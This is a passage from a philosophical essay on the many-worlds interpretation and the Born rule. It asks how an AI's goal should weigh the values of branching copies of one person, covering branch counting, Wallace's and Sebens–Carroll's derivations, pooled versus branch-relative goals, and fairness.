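In Baxter's model, the weights of the later observers add up to 1, so it gives no weight to a branch without an observer. A designer who applies the model to the flood by rescaling the weights gets the same 0.75 and 0.25 as before. Adding "no later Ada" as a further outcome, with a weight of 0.6, avoids this.

There is another reason to refuse the survivors-only rule. David Lewis thought that if many worlds were true, people should be terrified of it. *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction* (2023) quotes him as writing, "Everett's idea is elegant, but heaven forefend that it should be true!" The paper explains that a person always survives in some branches, even after falling from an aircraft without a parachute, and raises the prospect of an endless existence close to death.

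Such a future could mislead a pointer whether or not anybody should expect to experience it. Suppose Ada falls, and survives unhurt in branches with a total weight of one in a billion and with severe brain damage in branches with a total weight of one in a million. The injured copies then have 99.9 percent of the weight among the living ones. An AI that followed only the living copies would take nearly all its guidance from those least able to say what Ada wanted.

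The snapshot avoids that result, but it can bring quantum immortality back in another way. If Ada believed at nine o'clock that only her surviving selves mattered, an AI that followed her values might choose the risky treatment for her. The designer would then have to decide whether the AI should follow her values even in this case, or whether its goal should include the branches in which she dies, even though she would not want them counted.

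## How much each copy counts

Once the designer has decided which later women count as Ada, a huge number qualify, and most are very strange. Saunders explains in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* that a quantum state that starts out in one small region has some amplitude everywhere a moment later, so every detailed history has some amplitude too. In some branch, the atoms in Ada's brain shifted overnight and she woke up wanting every forest burned. Baxter (2026) points out in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* that the branches all come from one quantum state under the same laws, so some imaginable things never happen. But nearly every Ada that those laws allow is in some branch, usually one of tiny weight.

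Without weights, the strange Adas would cancel out the ordinary ones. Suppose Ada had 100 convictions at nine o'clock, and over the next two years chance independently reverses each one in branches with a total weight of one in a million. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of kept and reversed convictions occurs in some branch, and any particular conviction is reversed in exactly half of the combinations. If the AI gave each combination one vote, the Adas would be evenly divided on every question, and the AI would have no goal to pursue. With Born weights, each conviction keeps 99.9999 percent of the support, and the Ada who has reversed all 100 has a weight of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

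### Why counting branches fails

Giving every branch an equal share is appealing because each one contains a complete Ada who cannot detect her branch's Born weight, but it makes her share depend on how often her branch divides. Suppose the red lamp starts a process that splits its branch into 1,000, while the green branch stays whole. The red Adas then get 1,000/1,001 of the total, or 99.9 percent, although their combined Born weight is still 0.1.

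In reality the green branch would split too. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, says that people branch at least trillions of times per second, but that any figure is arbitrary because it depends on how finely we divide the state. Saunders adds that the count ignores the amplitudes. The number of branches with a red lamp depends on how the device and its surroundings respond to an atom on the right. If the atom's weight on the right fell from 0.1 to 10⁻³⁰, the ratio of red to green branches would still be 1,000 to 1. It would drop to zero only if the weight were exactly zero, which real laboratories never achieve.

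Using the rule in an AI's goal would also encourage cheating. Anyone in the red branch who measured 30 atoms, each with two possible results, would turn one red Ada into more than a billion. The AI itself could do this if it found the red Ada easier to please.

A variant of the rule gives each outcome an equal share at every split and divides that share among later branches, so red keeps one half however often it splits. This variant also ignores amplitudes, and Saunders cites a 2019 proof by Kelvin McQueen and Lev Vaidman that it would allow faster-than-light signals.

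Critics of branch counting disagree about what is wrong with it, even where the number of branches is clear. Suppose that the two colors have equal weight, that Ada has not looked yet, and that someone then makes a second two-way measurement in the green branch only. If she counts branches, her probability for green rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Before the second measurement, a bookmaker could offer her a bet that pays $15 on red and costs $15 on green. Afterwards, he could offer another that pays $10 on green and costs $20 on red. She would consider both fair and lose $5 in every branch. Wallace rejects counting because it is inconsistent over time in this way. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, reply that similar bets would guarantee a loss for people who are duplicated by ordinary means, and there equal odds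 seem reasonable. They object instead that the second measurement changed nothing about Ada or the lamp, so it should not change what she believes about the lamp.

*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if probability has any place in the many-worlds interpretation, all branches must have equal weight, and that the disorderly growth of branches would make even experimental statistics unpredictable. On this view, the failure of counting is a problem for many worlds itself, and its defenders need a positive argument for Born weights to answer it.

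### From equal branches to nine tenths and one tenth

Several of the positive arguments rely on the same two-step calculation. The version here follows Wallace and uses bets.

Start with an atom whose two halves have equal amplitudes. One bet pays Ada if the lamp is green and another pays her if it is red. They lead to these states:

Bet on green: √0.5 |green⟩ |paid⟩ + √0.5 |red⟩ |unpaid⟩

Bet on red: √0.5 |green⟩ |unpaid⟩ + √0.5 |red⟩ |paid⟩

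Now suppose somebody erases every trace of the color and leaves only the fact of whether Ada was paid. Both states become

√0.5 |paid⟩ + √0.5 |unpaid⟩

The two bets now have the same physical result. If Ada cares about the money and not the color, she has no reason to prefer either bet, so the two branches matter equally. This step doesn't work with the original lamp because, after erasure, the bet on green leaves "paid" with amplitude √0.9, while the bet on red leaves it with amplitude √0.1.

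The second step divides the heavier branch. If the lamp is green, a machine rolls a quantum die with nine equally weighted faces. Unitary evolution keeps the sum of the squared amplitudes fixed, so each of the nine parts gets a square of 0.1:

√0.9 |green⟩ → √0.1 |green 1⟩ + √0.1 |green 2⟩ + … + √0.1 |green 9⟩

With the red branch, there are now ten branches of equal amplitude. By the first step they all matter equally, and nine of them are green, so green matters nine times as much as red. For weights that are not ratios of whole numbers, the argument also requires continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the amplitudes must not cause a jump in how much a branch matters.

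The algebra is not in dispute, but someone who counts branches will object that the die has just made eight more green Adas and that this should matter. The arguments differ mainly in how they justify ignoring the die.

### Wallace's premises

The physicist David Deutsch first argued in 1999 that rational people in a branching world must bet according to the Born rule. Wallace turned the argument into a formal proof. Four of his axioms specify which options exist: Ada can always receive any of the rewards, she can create branches with any weights and erase irrelevant details, and slightly altered versions of each option are also available. Six more axioms constrain her preferences.

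| Axiom | What it requires of Ada |
|---|---|
| Ordering | She ranks her options consistently |
| Diachronic consistency | If every later Ada will prefer one way of continuing, the earlier Ada prefers it too |
| Microstate indifference | She ignores details too fine to matter to her |
| Branching indifference | She does not mind a split that leaves all her rewards unchanged |
| State supervenience | She cares which physical state results, not how anyone describes it or brings it about |
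| Solution continuity | Tiny changes to the options do not reverse her preference |

Branching indifference implies that the Ada who saw green doesn't mind whether the machine rolls the die, because her reward stays the same. Diachronic consistency then implies that the earlier Ada doesn't mind either. Wallace proves from all ten axioms that Ada must choose as if she multiplied the value of each outcome by its Born weight and picked the option with the highest total.

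His defense of the axioms is mostly practical. Branching happens constantly, nobody can control it, and there is no exact number of branches, so nobody could act on a preference about branching. Diachronic consistency is necessary because carrying out any plan takes time, and a person constantly at odds with her later selves could not carry one out.

*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that Wallace shows only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, and that the real question is whether to accept them. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* finds some formal problems in the proof and suggests corrections. A companion paper on the proof's concepts and axioms denies that the result makes it rational for people in a branching world to decide by the Born rule.

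The philosopher David Albert attacks the argument with a deliberately silly alternative, in which Ada multiplies each branch's Born weight by her body mass there, because "there is more of her" in that branch. If she weighs 60 kilograms at the forest station and 90 at the hospital, the products are 54 and 9, so the forest Ada gets 86 percent and the hospital Ada 14. Wallace answers that this rule is less rational than the Born rule because it violates diachronic consistency. Ada does not care about dieting for its own sake, but the rule makes her want her luckier successors to gain weight and the unlucky ones to lose it, and she would have reason to hire minders to make them do so. An AI with this rule in its goal would have a similar reason to overfeed whichever Ada it was serving best.

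The philosopher Adam Elga suggested a more appealing alternative. A student who prefers physics to history might most want one later self to study each. Ada may have let the lamp decide for this reason. Wallace replies that if the Ada at the hospital would still rather move north, her preference is inconsistent over time. If she wouldn't, "hospital job chosen by the lamp" is worth more to her than an ordinary hospital job, and the Born rule can treat it as a separate reward. The second answer is fair, but it also shows how much one can count as part of a reward without contradicting the theorem.

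### Doubt in the moment before looking

Sebens and Carroll want a proof about belief instead of preference, and they use Vaidman's observation that a person can be uncertain after the split. A laboratory device decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds. So for a moment there are two Adas, and neither knows which color is beside her, even if both know the entire quantum state.

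Their main premise is the Epistemic Separability Principle. It holds that Ada's belief about the lamp should depend only on the joint state of herself and the lamp, whatever happens elsewhere. Suppose the two colors have equal weight, and a screen in the next room shows a sun with the green lamp and a moon with the red one. A technician could have wired the screen the other way round. The argument compares the two wirings:

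1. Rewiring the screen leaves the joint state of Ada and the lamp unchanged, so the probability of red is the same under both wirings.
2. It also leaves the joint state of Ada and the screen unchanged, since sun and moon each have half the weight under either wiring. So the probability of the sun is the same too.
3. Under the first wiring, the sun appears exactly where the lamp is green. Under the second, it appears exactly where the lamp is red.

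The probability of green therefore equals the probability of the sun, which equals the probability of red, and each is 1/2. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, step 2 fails because rewiring changes the sun's weight from 0.9 to 0.1. Dividing the green branch into nine parts solves this, and the principle permits the division because it happens in the surroundings and does not affect Ada or the lamp.

The proof requires two Adas to exist while they are still physically identical, so Sebens and Carroll assume that the whole world branches at once. If only the affected region branches, there is still just one Ada until light from the lamp reaches her, so she can't be uncertain about which Ada she is. They think their assumption is less arbitrary than local branching, and they call the derivation provisional.

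Sebens and Carroll also discuss the objection, which they find in Adrian Kent and several other writers, that such proofs are circular. Their own proof describes Ada and the lamp by a density matrix, and people usually trust density matrices because they give the right probabilities. Sebens and Carroll reply that the matrix is well defined without any mention of probability, and that it also determines how an isolated part of the world will evolve, which is reason enough to call it the state of that part. Another form of the objection concerns decoherence itself. We ignore the remaining interference between branches because it is small, but "small" may only mean "improbable". Here Sebens and Carroll assume that branches exist. Saunders answers that the approximation concerns the distance between two quantum states, which is a geometric fact.

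The physicist Wojciech Zurek earlier used a similar symmetry, which he called envariance. Suppose the equal-weight lamp is green where the air is in state G and red where it is in state R. An operation on the air alone could exchange G and R, so that red goes with G. As Sebens and Carroll summarize the argument, Zurek assumes that the lamp's probabilities depend only on the lamp's own state, and that nothing done to the air changes that state. Green is as probable as G before the exchange, and red is as probable as G afterwards. Since neither the lamp's probabilities nor the air's have changed, green and red are equally probable. Sebens and Carroll find this compelling as an argument for the numbers, but object that Zurek doesn't explain what the probabilities are probabilities *of* when Ada knows that both colors will occur.

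### Weights that do not depend on anyone's beliefs

Saunders groups similar histories until each group has the same small amplitude, then counts the groups rather than every branch with a non-zero amplitude. If the square of that amplitude is 0.0001, there are 9,000 green groups and 1,000 red ones. If it is 0.000001, there are 900,000 green groups and 100,000 red ones. The ratio is nine to one in both cases, and the process that split the red branch into 1,000 branches doesn't change it.

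Saunders takes the method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 counted the microscopic states of a gas by dividing the space of possible states into cells of equal volume. Groups that are too small would interfere with each other, so their size has a lower limit and the count has rounding errors. Longer histories allow smaller groups, which reduces the errors.

One could object that Saunders assumed the squares instead of deriving them, since the same method would produce a different rule if the size of a state were measured with some other power of the amplitudes. He replies that only the square gives a space in which states can be orthogonal (perfectly distinguishable), so the choice is already built into quantum mechanics. He partly concedes another objection, that treating equal-amplitude groups as equally probable assumes what it should prove, and he relies on Deutsch's symmetry argument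 for that step. His approach does let him answer Albert's complaint that facts about how people should bet can't explain why experiments give the results they do. He can say that those results are the common ones among the branches.

Other writers postulate the same proportions. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) describes a version with a continuous infinity of worlds, in which the fraction of worlds with each outcome equals that outcome's Born weight. McKenzie, in *Many Discrete Worlds*, proposes a finite number of worlds that never split and exist in Born proportions from the start, but accepts the Born rule as given.

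Lela (2026), in *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight*, needs neither bets nor beliefs. The theorem is about stable records, such as an entry in the logbook. It assumes that when a record can be refined into two more detailed and mutually exclusive ones, its weight is the sum of theirs. It also assumes that records with the same possibilities for refinement have the same weight, and that enough refinements exist. The weight can then depend only on the size *r* of the amplitude, and the function *g* that gives it must satisfy

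g(√(r₁² + r₂²)) = g(r₁) + g(r₂)

for all r₁ and r₂. The only solutions that are never negative have the form g(r) = c r², where c is a constant. Ada's green branch, divided by the nine-sided die, shows how other rules fail:

| Weight of a branch | Green branch undivided | Sum of its nine parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every branch | 1 | 9 |
| Amplitude | 0.949 | 2.85 |
| Squared amplitude | 0.9 | 0.9 |
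| Fourth power of amplitude | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Lela presents the theorem as conditional and says it does not reconstruct a whole theory of probability. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* criticizes recent accounts of probability in many worlds more generally, arguing that they are vulnerable because they depend on probability theory itself.

### Greaves on caring about every successor

Like Lu, Greaves (2003) holds in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that Ada has nothing to be uncertain about before noon. But Ada still has to make decisions that affect both of her successors. Greaves argues that whatever reasons people have to care about their one future self in an unbranching world are reasons for Ada to care about all of hers. The Born weights then measure how much she should care about each.

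This interpretation makes an assumption in Deutsch's proof harder to justify. The proof tacitly assumed that a rational person is indifferent between two ways of carrying out the same measurement with the same payoffs, an assumption Wallace identified and named measurement neutrality. It seems harmless if Ada is merely unsure what she will see, but if she is dividing goods among real successors, she might well care whether one method produces more of them. Greaves accepts that the assumption loses its justification without uncertainty, and concludes that people in a branching world should adopt the Born rule as something close to a basic principle of rationality. Decision theory then shows that the principle is coherent, but it cannot persuade someone who rejects it.

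Greaves gives another reason we need such a principle. Without one, many-worlds quantum mechanics predicts only that every possible result occurs in some branch, so no experiment could support the theory.

### Several Adas in one branch

All these arguments assign weights to branches, but one branch can contain more than one Ada. In *The Born Rule Dies*, Page (2009) considers a universe so large that exact duplicates of any laboratory exist far apart. Suppose one branch contains two identical Adas beside identical devices, and the lamp on one device turns green while the lamp on the other turns red. "An Ada sees green" has probability 1, and so does "an Ada sees red". These probabilities add up to 2, so they can't be Ada's probabilities of finding each color when she looks.

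Page concludes that the Born rule works for an imaginary observer who can see the whole universe but not for the people inside it, who need an additional rule. He proposes two minimal requirements for that rule: an observation that occurs nowhere in the quantum state has probability zero, and two observations are equally probable if the state definitely contains equal numbers of them. Many different rules meet both requirements.

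Sebens and Carroll propose giving every observer the weight of her branch and then rescaling, so that the probability of being observer *i* is

wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …)

Suppose someone in the red branch makes 99 exact duplicates of Ada before she looks at the lamp. The hundred red Adas have a combined weight of 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the one green Ada has a weight of 0.9, so an Ada who hasn't looked yet should be 92 percent confident of red. The formula breaks down if the number of observers in a branch grows so fast that the sum is infinite. An alternative rule divides each branch's weight among the Adas in it, which leaves red at 10 percent. With one Ada per branch, both rules reduce to the Born rule.

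Sebens and Carroll's rule may be right about what Ada should believe, since she could easily be one of the duplicates. But if an AI's goal followed this rule, anyone able to duplicate Ada could take over the goal, which is also a weakness of UDASSA. Born weights prevent cheating by measurement but not by duplication, so the designer has to add a rule such as sharing. This is a reason to doubt that the probability of being a particular Ada should always equal her influence on the AI.

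### From weight to influence

None of these authors discusses how much influence different copies should have over an AI's goal. They discuss what a person should expect, or how she should choose on behalf of her own successors. To get from there to a goal, the designer needs a further premise: *the values of each Ada should influence the AI in proportion to the Born weight of her branch.*

The AI doesn't need this premise to make predictions. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: that the atom had a weight of 0.9 on the left, or that it had a weight of 0.1 there. Seeing a green lamp should raise the first hypothesis's probability to 0.9, but only if the AI treats Born weights as probabilities. Its evidence for quantum mechanics consists of many such observations, so it could hardly keep trusting the theory if it rejected the Born rule in its forecasts. This evidence doesn't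 constrain the AI's goal. A government may spend more on flood defenses for a large town than for a small one and still give each town's mayor one vote. Similarly, Born weight could measure how much it matters what happens to the hospital Ada without measuring how much authority her opinions have.

If the weight is a degree of care and not a probability, the arguments from uncertainty are much weaker. They concern an Ada who has not yet looked at the lamp, and the designer at nine o'clock is not in that position. Sebens and Carroll suggest a way to get from belief to action, in which people choose now as their successors, before looking, will wish they had chosen. But they admit that this works only if each successor cares solely about her own branch. One could replace their premise about belief with a moral one, that an Ada's influence should not change because of events that don't affect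 her, and much of the algebra would still work. The new premise is attractive, but it would need its own defense.

Wallace's theorem applies better here, because it is already about preferences. It works for an Ada who approves in advance of whatever each successor comes to want for her own branch. It doesn't help if the forest Ada wants wild land protected in every branch and the hospital Ada wants medicine put first in every one. Diachronic consistency requires the earlier Ada to prefer what all her successors prefer, but they have no common preference on this question.

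The arguments of Saunders and Lela are the easiest to adapt, because the quantities they define do not depend on anyone's beliefs. Lela's additivity becomes the requirement that a split divides an Ada's influence among her successors without increasing the total. Without this requirement, people could gain influence by measuring atoms, which is a good practical reason to accept it. The other main premise is easier to reject, because it implies that two Adas with the same possibilities for further branching have the same influence, whatever else is true of them. Someone might think that an Ada who has suffered more, or thought harder about the question, deserves a greater say.

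The philosopher Huw Price's objections appear in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008). As Wallace describes his view, someone whose choices create many successors should treat them as a just ruler treats subjects, and should not let one suffer badly so that others can benefit. Wallace replies that most of this fits within the Born rule if bad outcomes get lower scores. The earlier forest plan is worth 10 to the forest Ada and 0 to the hospital Ada, while a compromise might be worth 8.5 and 6. By plain weighted averages, the forest plan wins by 9 to 8.25. If the AI takes the square root of each score before averaging, which gives more importance to gains for whoever is worse off, the compromise wins by 2.87 to 2.85.

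Price might want more than this, such as a rule that no gain elsewhere can justify terrible suffering in any branch, however small its weight. Wallace objects that such a rule violates continuity, although he allows that a version of the theorem with infinitely bad outcomes could include it. A more immediate problem for an AI is that whatever it does will turn out terribly for a copy of Ada in some branch of tiny weight, so the rule would either forbid every action or fail to choose between them.

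Even a designer who accepts Born weights has to decide how to compare the two women's scores. Wallace's theorem leaves the unit of a person's utility open, which is harmless when only one person is choosing. If the hospital plan is worth 10 to the hospital Ada and nothing to the forest Ada, it loses to the forest plan 1 to 9 after weighting. If we measure the hospital Ada's utility in units a tenth as large, the same plan is worth 100 to her and wins 10 to 9, even though the branch weights and both women's preferences are the same.

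## Acting for one copy or for all of them

The scores of the forest Ada and the hospital Ada need a common scale only if someone adds them. A designer can avoid adding them by choosing a branch-relative goal, which serves the local Ada in each branch, instead of a pooled goal.

This choice is easy to confuse with one about scope. The AI beside the hospital Ada could count results in the red branch only or across the whole quantum state. In the simplest case, it would do exactly the same things either way, even though the first option sounds selfish and the second generous.

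### Why scope usually makes no difference

Number the branches from 1 to n. Let wᵢ be the weight of branch i and aᵢ what the AI there does. Let Vᵢ(aᵢ) be how good the results are, by whatever standard the goal applies in that branch. Assume that an action affects only the branch where the AI takes it and that branch's descendants, and that total value is a weighted sum:

T = w₁V₁(a₁) + w₂V₂(a₂) + … + wₙVₙ(aₙ)

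Each action appears in only one term, so changing a₂ affects only the term for branch 2. The best a₂ is therefore the one that maximizes V₂, whatever the AIs in other branches do. The weight w₂ can't change which option is best, because it multiplies the value of every option in branch 2 by the same positive number. An AI in branch 2 that maximizes T therefore acts the same as one that maximizes only V₂.

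If the branch divides again after the AI has acted, V₂ is the average over its descendants, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. For example, the rainstorm splits the red branch into parts of weight 0.07 and 0.03. A plan that scores 6 in the first part and 16 in the second adds 0.42 + 0.48 = 0.9 to the total. With rescaled weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the plan's average score is 9, and multiplying this by the red branch's weight of 0.1 also gives 0.9.

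Decoherence supports the assumption about what an action can affect. The weighted sum is close to Greaves's view on caring about successors by weight. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price adds that this view, if it works, applies to anything of value in a future branch, not only to a person's own successors. Neither was writing about AI, but the derivation needs nothing more.

Some writers on ethics reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding responds to the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that people in a branching world should drive ultracautiously to minimize the number of branches in which they injure someone. Vinding replies that extreme caution has victims too, because it makes people less effective at preventing suffering. A small chance of a terrible accident in a single world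 is also just as worth avoiding as accident branches of the same weight in many worlds. Vinding admits that a wish to preserve common sense may have biased this conclusion. The post *ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* also predicts that decisions will stay the same, and suggests that many worlds should instead affect how people feel about events in their lives.

Ignoring the strangest quantum outcomes is fine for prediction, but *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) doubts that their existence is morally harmless. If observers really split, somebody's future contains a phone that turns into a likeness of a salamander, and some patient's future contains every possible outcome of a treatment that depends on quantum processes.

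### The garden and the library

Whose values the AI serves matters much more than scope. Suppose the AI in each branch has a plot of land and can build either a garden or a library on it.

| | Weight | Garden | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada who saw green | 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
| Ada who saw red | 0.1 | 0 | 20 |

Under a pooled goal, the garden scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 and the library scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6. The AI builds gardens in both branches, although the hospital Ada gets nothing from hers. Counting results only in the red branch would not help her, because it multiplies both scores by 0.1, so the garden still scores higher. Under a branch-relative goal, the AI builds a garden in the green branch and a library in the red one, for a total of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11.

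The scores of 11 and 9 don't show that the branch-relative goal is better, because each is the score of one goal's best policy by that goal's own standard. The branch-relative goal scores each building by the values of the woman who lives beside it. The pooled goal scores every building by both women's values, so a garden is worth 9.0 and a library 5.6 wherever they stand. By the pooled standard, a garden in the green branch and a library in the red one score 0.9 × 9.0 + 0.1 × 5.6 = 8.66, which is less than the 9.0 for gardens in both.

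The right standard depends on what the women's values are about. If the hospital Ada wants somewhere to read, a library in the other branch is no use to her, so 11 is the right figure. If the forest Ada thinks green space is better for people everywhere, she has a reason to object to the library in the red branch, even though she will never see it.

The pooled result also depends heavily on the weights. If the two copies had equal weights, the garden would score 5 and the library 12, so the AI would build libraries everywhere. The choice changes from garden to library when the weight of the green branch falls below about 0.77. With a branch-relative goal, each woman gets what she prefers whatever the weights are, so the designer does not have to accept the case for Born weights first.

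All the pooled figures assume that the two women's points are worth the same. If the hospital Ada's points were worth a third as much, the library would win 9.6 to 9.0, but the branch-relative choice would not change. The women's shared past may help match the two scales. Both remember a sister, and a designer could decide that her recovery from an illness is worth 10 points to each woman. That still assumes that they care about her equally after two years apart.

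The two goals agree as long as the AI doesn't know which branch it is in. Before it reads the logbook, the same program has the same inputs in both branches, so it must do the same thing in both. Building gardens then scores 9.0 and building libraries scores 5.6, even under the branch-relative goal. Reading the logbook is worth 2 points under the branch-relative goal, because the AI can then build the library where somebody wants it, but it is worth nothing under the pooled goal.

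The branch-relative goal is also more practical. The AI in the red branch can ask the hospital Ada what she wants, but it can only estimate what the forest Ada wants. Under a pooled goal, the hospital Ada also has good reason to switch off the AI when it works against her wishes.

### When the total depends on the spread between branches

The derivation works with a weaker assumption than a weighted sum. If the AI knows exactly what each action will lead to in its own branch, it should still do its best there under any rule that raises the overall value whenever one branch improves and the others stay the same. But someone who values equality for its own sake may think that an improvement in one branch lowers the overall value.

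Price gives the example of a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. No child is worse off under the second will, yet many people would call it worse because it is unjust. To see how a penalty for inequality affects the AI, suppose the total is the weighted average of the two women's scores minus 0.2 times the gap between them. The forest Ada has her garden and scores 10. In the red branch, the AI can build a full library worth 20 to the hospital Ada or a small one worth 10. The full library gives a total of 11 − 2 = 9, and the small one gives 10 − 0 = 10. The AI therefore builds the small library, which is worse for the hospital Ada, to keep her level with a woman she will never hear from. An AI that counted only the red branch would build the full one.

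Price argues that decision theory cannot exclude such preferences, even though they look perverse. Decision theory takes people's preferences as given, provided they concern something real, and on the many-worlds view the whole quantum state is real. He sums this up as "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference". Even the rule of maximizing the Born-weighted sum is a preference about the whole state, so it is only one candidate among others. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* uses the same point and notes that preferences about the overall branching structure would make no sense in a classical world.

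Price's main example is a swimmer who loses a leg to a shark. A clinic offers to copy the remaining leg and attach the copy. The swimmer then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless in another ward. Price says his unease does not lessen if the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. In a single world, we can ignore the patient for whom an operation might go wrong because we are confident he will not exist, but in a branching world he does exist and his pain is real, however low the weight of his branch.

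The example is persuasive partly because the surgeons steal the leg, harming one person to benefit another. A risky operation in a branching world does not take the patient's good result from the successor who fares badly. Still, a single action before the split produces both successors, so Price's objection applies to the averaging inside V₂. He suggests limiting how badly any successor may fare. He also suggests that unequal good luck is less objectionable than unequal bad luck. Someone who accepted this might happily play lotteries, since many successors would each lose a little so that one would be certain to win the jackpot.

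He also distinguishes branch counting from a view he calls Outcome Egalitarianism, in which every kind of outcome that occurs has a claim to be considered, but no outcome is assigned a number. This avoids the counting problem, but an AI would struggle to act on it, because nearly every imaginable outcome occurs somewhere and the view includes no rule for settling conflicting claims.

A milder departure from the weighted sum gives extra importance to whoever is worst off. *Inequality Penalty* quotes a conversation on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast in which the guest defends this for choices about one's own future. The guest says people may reasonably put more weight on their worst-off possible self because only one of their possible selves will be actual. Carroll then realized that he needed to think about this in the context of many worlds, where all the possible selves are actual.

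Suppose the total is half the weighted average plus half the lowest score anywhere. The AI in the red branch can choose a safe plan that gives the hospital Ada a score of 8 for certain, or a risky one that splits her branch evenly between scores of 4 and 14. If it counts only the red branch, the safe plan's total is 8 and the risky plan's is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. But if an Ada in some part of the green branch already scores 0, the lowest score is 0 under either plan. Only the average then matters, and the risky plan wins because its average in the red branch is 9 rather than 8. Since some copy of Ada is always doing about as badly as anyone can, an AI that counted the whole quantum state would almost never have reason to protect the worst-off copy within its reach.

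### Fairness by quantum lottery

Papineau and Rowe (2023) argue in *The MWI and Distributive Justice* that many worlds should change one kind of decision even if we keep the usual weights and scores. Ann and Bill have a painful disease, and each week there is one dose of a drug. It relieves 6 units of pain if Ann takes it and 4 if Bill does. Over a year, giving every dose to Ann relieves 312 units, and giving Bill 40 percent of the doses relieves 270.4. Most people would still want Bill to have some. If fairness is worth 100 units, sharing scores 58.4 units higher.

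Now suppose the disease lasts only one week, so there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann relieves 6 units. A lottery with a 60 percent chance for Ann and a 40 percent chance for Bill relieves 5.2 on average. In a single world, Papineau and Rowe see no good reason to hold the lottery, because a chance of relief is worth nothing to Bill if he loses. In a branching world, a quantum lottery gives real relief to Bill's successors in branches with a total weight of 0.4. The benefit of a single dose can then be divided, and the gain in fairness can make up for the lost 0.8 units, though they add that whether it does depends on the details of each case.

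The comparison with the year of treatment is weaker than they suggest. The Bill who suffers in March is the same man who gets relief in April, but a Bill who loses the quantum lottery stays in pain all week while somebody else in another branch gets the benefit.

If we accept the argument anyway, it reduces the difference between the two goals for Ada. By the pooled standard, gardens everywhere score 9.0, and a garden in the green branch with a library in the red one scores 8.66. If giving each woman something she wants has a fairness value of more than 0.34, the AI with the pooled goal should build the library in the red branch too. It doesn't need a lottery, because the lamp has already divided the branches.

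### Whether a repeated experience counts again

The weighted sum also fails if an experience adds less value when an exact copy of it occurs elsewhere. Wei Dai raises this problem in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. Suppose 100 computers are running the same simulation of our world, in perfect step, and the operators have almost no money left. They can shut down 99 and keep one running until the end of the universe, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is one in either case, but Dai prefers the first option because extra identical copies seem to add little.

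Nick Bostrom disagrees. A commenter under Dai's post quotes him as finding it implausible that torturing somebody would be less wrong if an exact copy of that person's resulting brain state existed elsewhere. Another commenter suggests that indifference between Dai's two options would look more reasonable if someone else were certain to keep another 50 copies running. In a large enough universe, someone is always certain to keep some copies running. The commenter tests this view with a third option, turning everything off and spending the money on a good time. He still finds this worse than the other two, so he concludes that indifference between them is counterintuitive but not wrong.

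The many-worlds interpretation makes Dai's position harder to hold. If exact copies add almost nothing, Ada's death in one branch should hardly matter while an identical Ada lives on in another. Dai says the intuition does not extend fully to quantum branches, but has no theory to explain why.

The view also conflicts with the argument for Born weights that uses a nine-sided quantum die. If Ada doesn't look at the die, all nine green Adas have the same experience. Someone who counts identical experiences only once counts one green experience and one red one, and so rejects the nine-to-one ratio. Treating weight as how much of an experience exists, rather than how many times it occurs, avoids the conflict. But then the claim that copies add nothing no longer reduces anyone's share.

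If repeats added nothing, the AIs in different branches would have to coordinate. Suppose the AI can play one of two pieces of music to a man the lamp hasn't affected, so he is having the same experiences in both branches. One piece is worth 10 to him and the other 9. By branch weights, playing the better piece in both branches scores 10, and playing a different piece in each scores 9.9 at best. If an exact repeat adds nothing and weights don't matter, playing the better piece twice still scores 10, but playing both pieces scores 19. The AI in the red branch should then play the worse piece just because the AI in the green branch is playing the better one. Such cases are rare. After two years apart, the two Adas probably have hardly any experiences that match exactly, and the same is true of the people around them.

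The opposite extreme is to count every branch in full. *Ethics in Many Worlds* illustrates this with a choice between five hours at a spa today and two hours in ten days' time. If the world splits into ten every day, the later visit provides 2 × 10¹⁰ hours of pleasure. On this view, an AI should postpone nearly everything good and get everything bad over with early. A philosopher of physics told the post's author that the argument probably depends on being able to count branches. If the branches' total weight stays constant, the later visit is worth two hours and the earlier one five. Vinding denies this explosive growth on the grounds that the other worlds were there all along and only diverge.

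In the discussion under *Ethics in Many Worlds*, the author asks why weight should affect moral importance when an experience feels the same at any weight. If it does, Ada's welfare would also seem to matter far less today than yesterday, when her branch was heavier. A commenter replies that weight is a way of counting experiences, not a property of them, just as a crowd's happiness counts for more than one person's without feeling any stronger. The derivation of T removes the practical part of the worry, because the loss of weight since yesterday multiplies all of today's options by the same factor. It does not answer the moral question, which arises again whenever one action affects branches of different weights.

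### Choices fixed before the lamp lights

Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its policy as if it did not yet know where it is, then follows that policy whatever it learns. This changes nothing with the weighted sum, because the best policy is to take the best action in each branch. It matters when the results in one branch depend on what the AI would do in another. This dependence doesn't require a signal between branches, because it can come from something that happened before the split.

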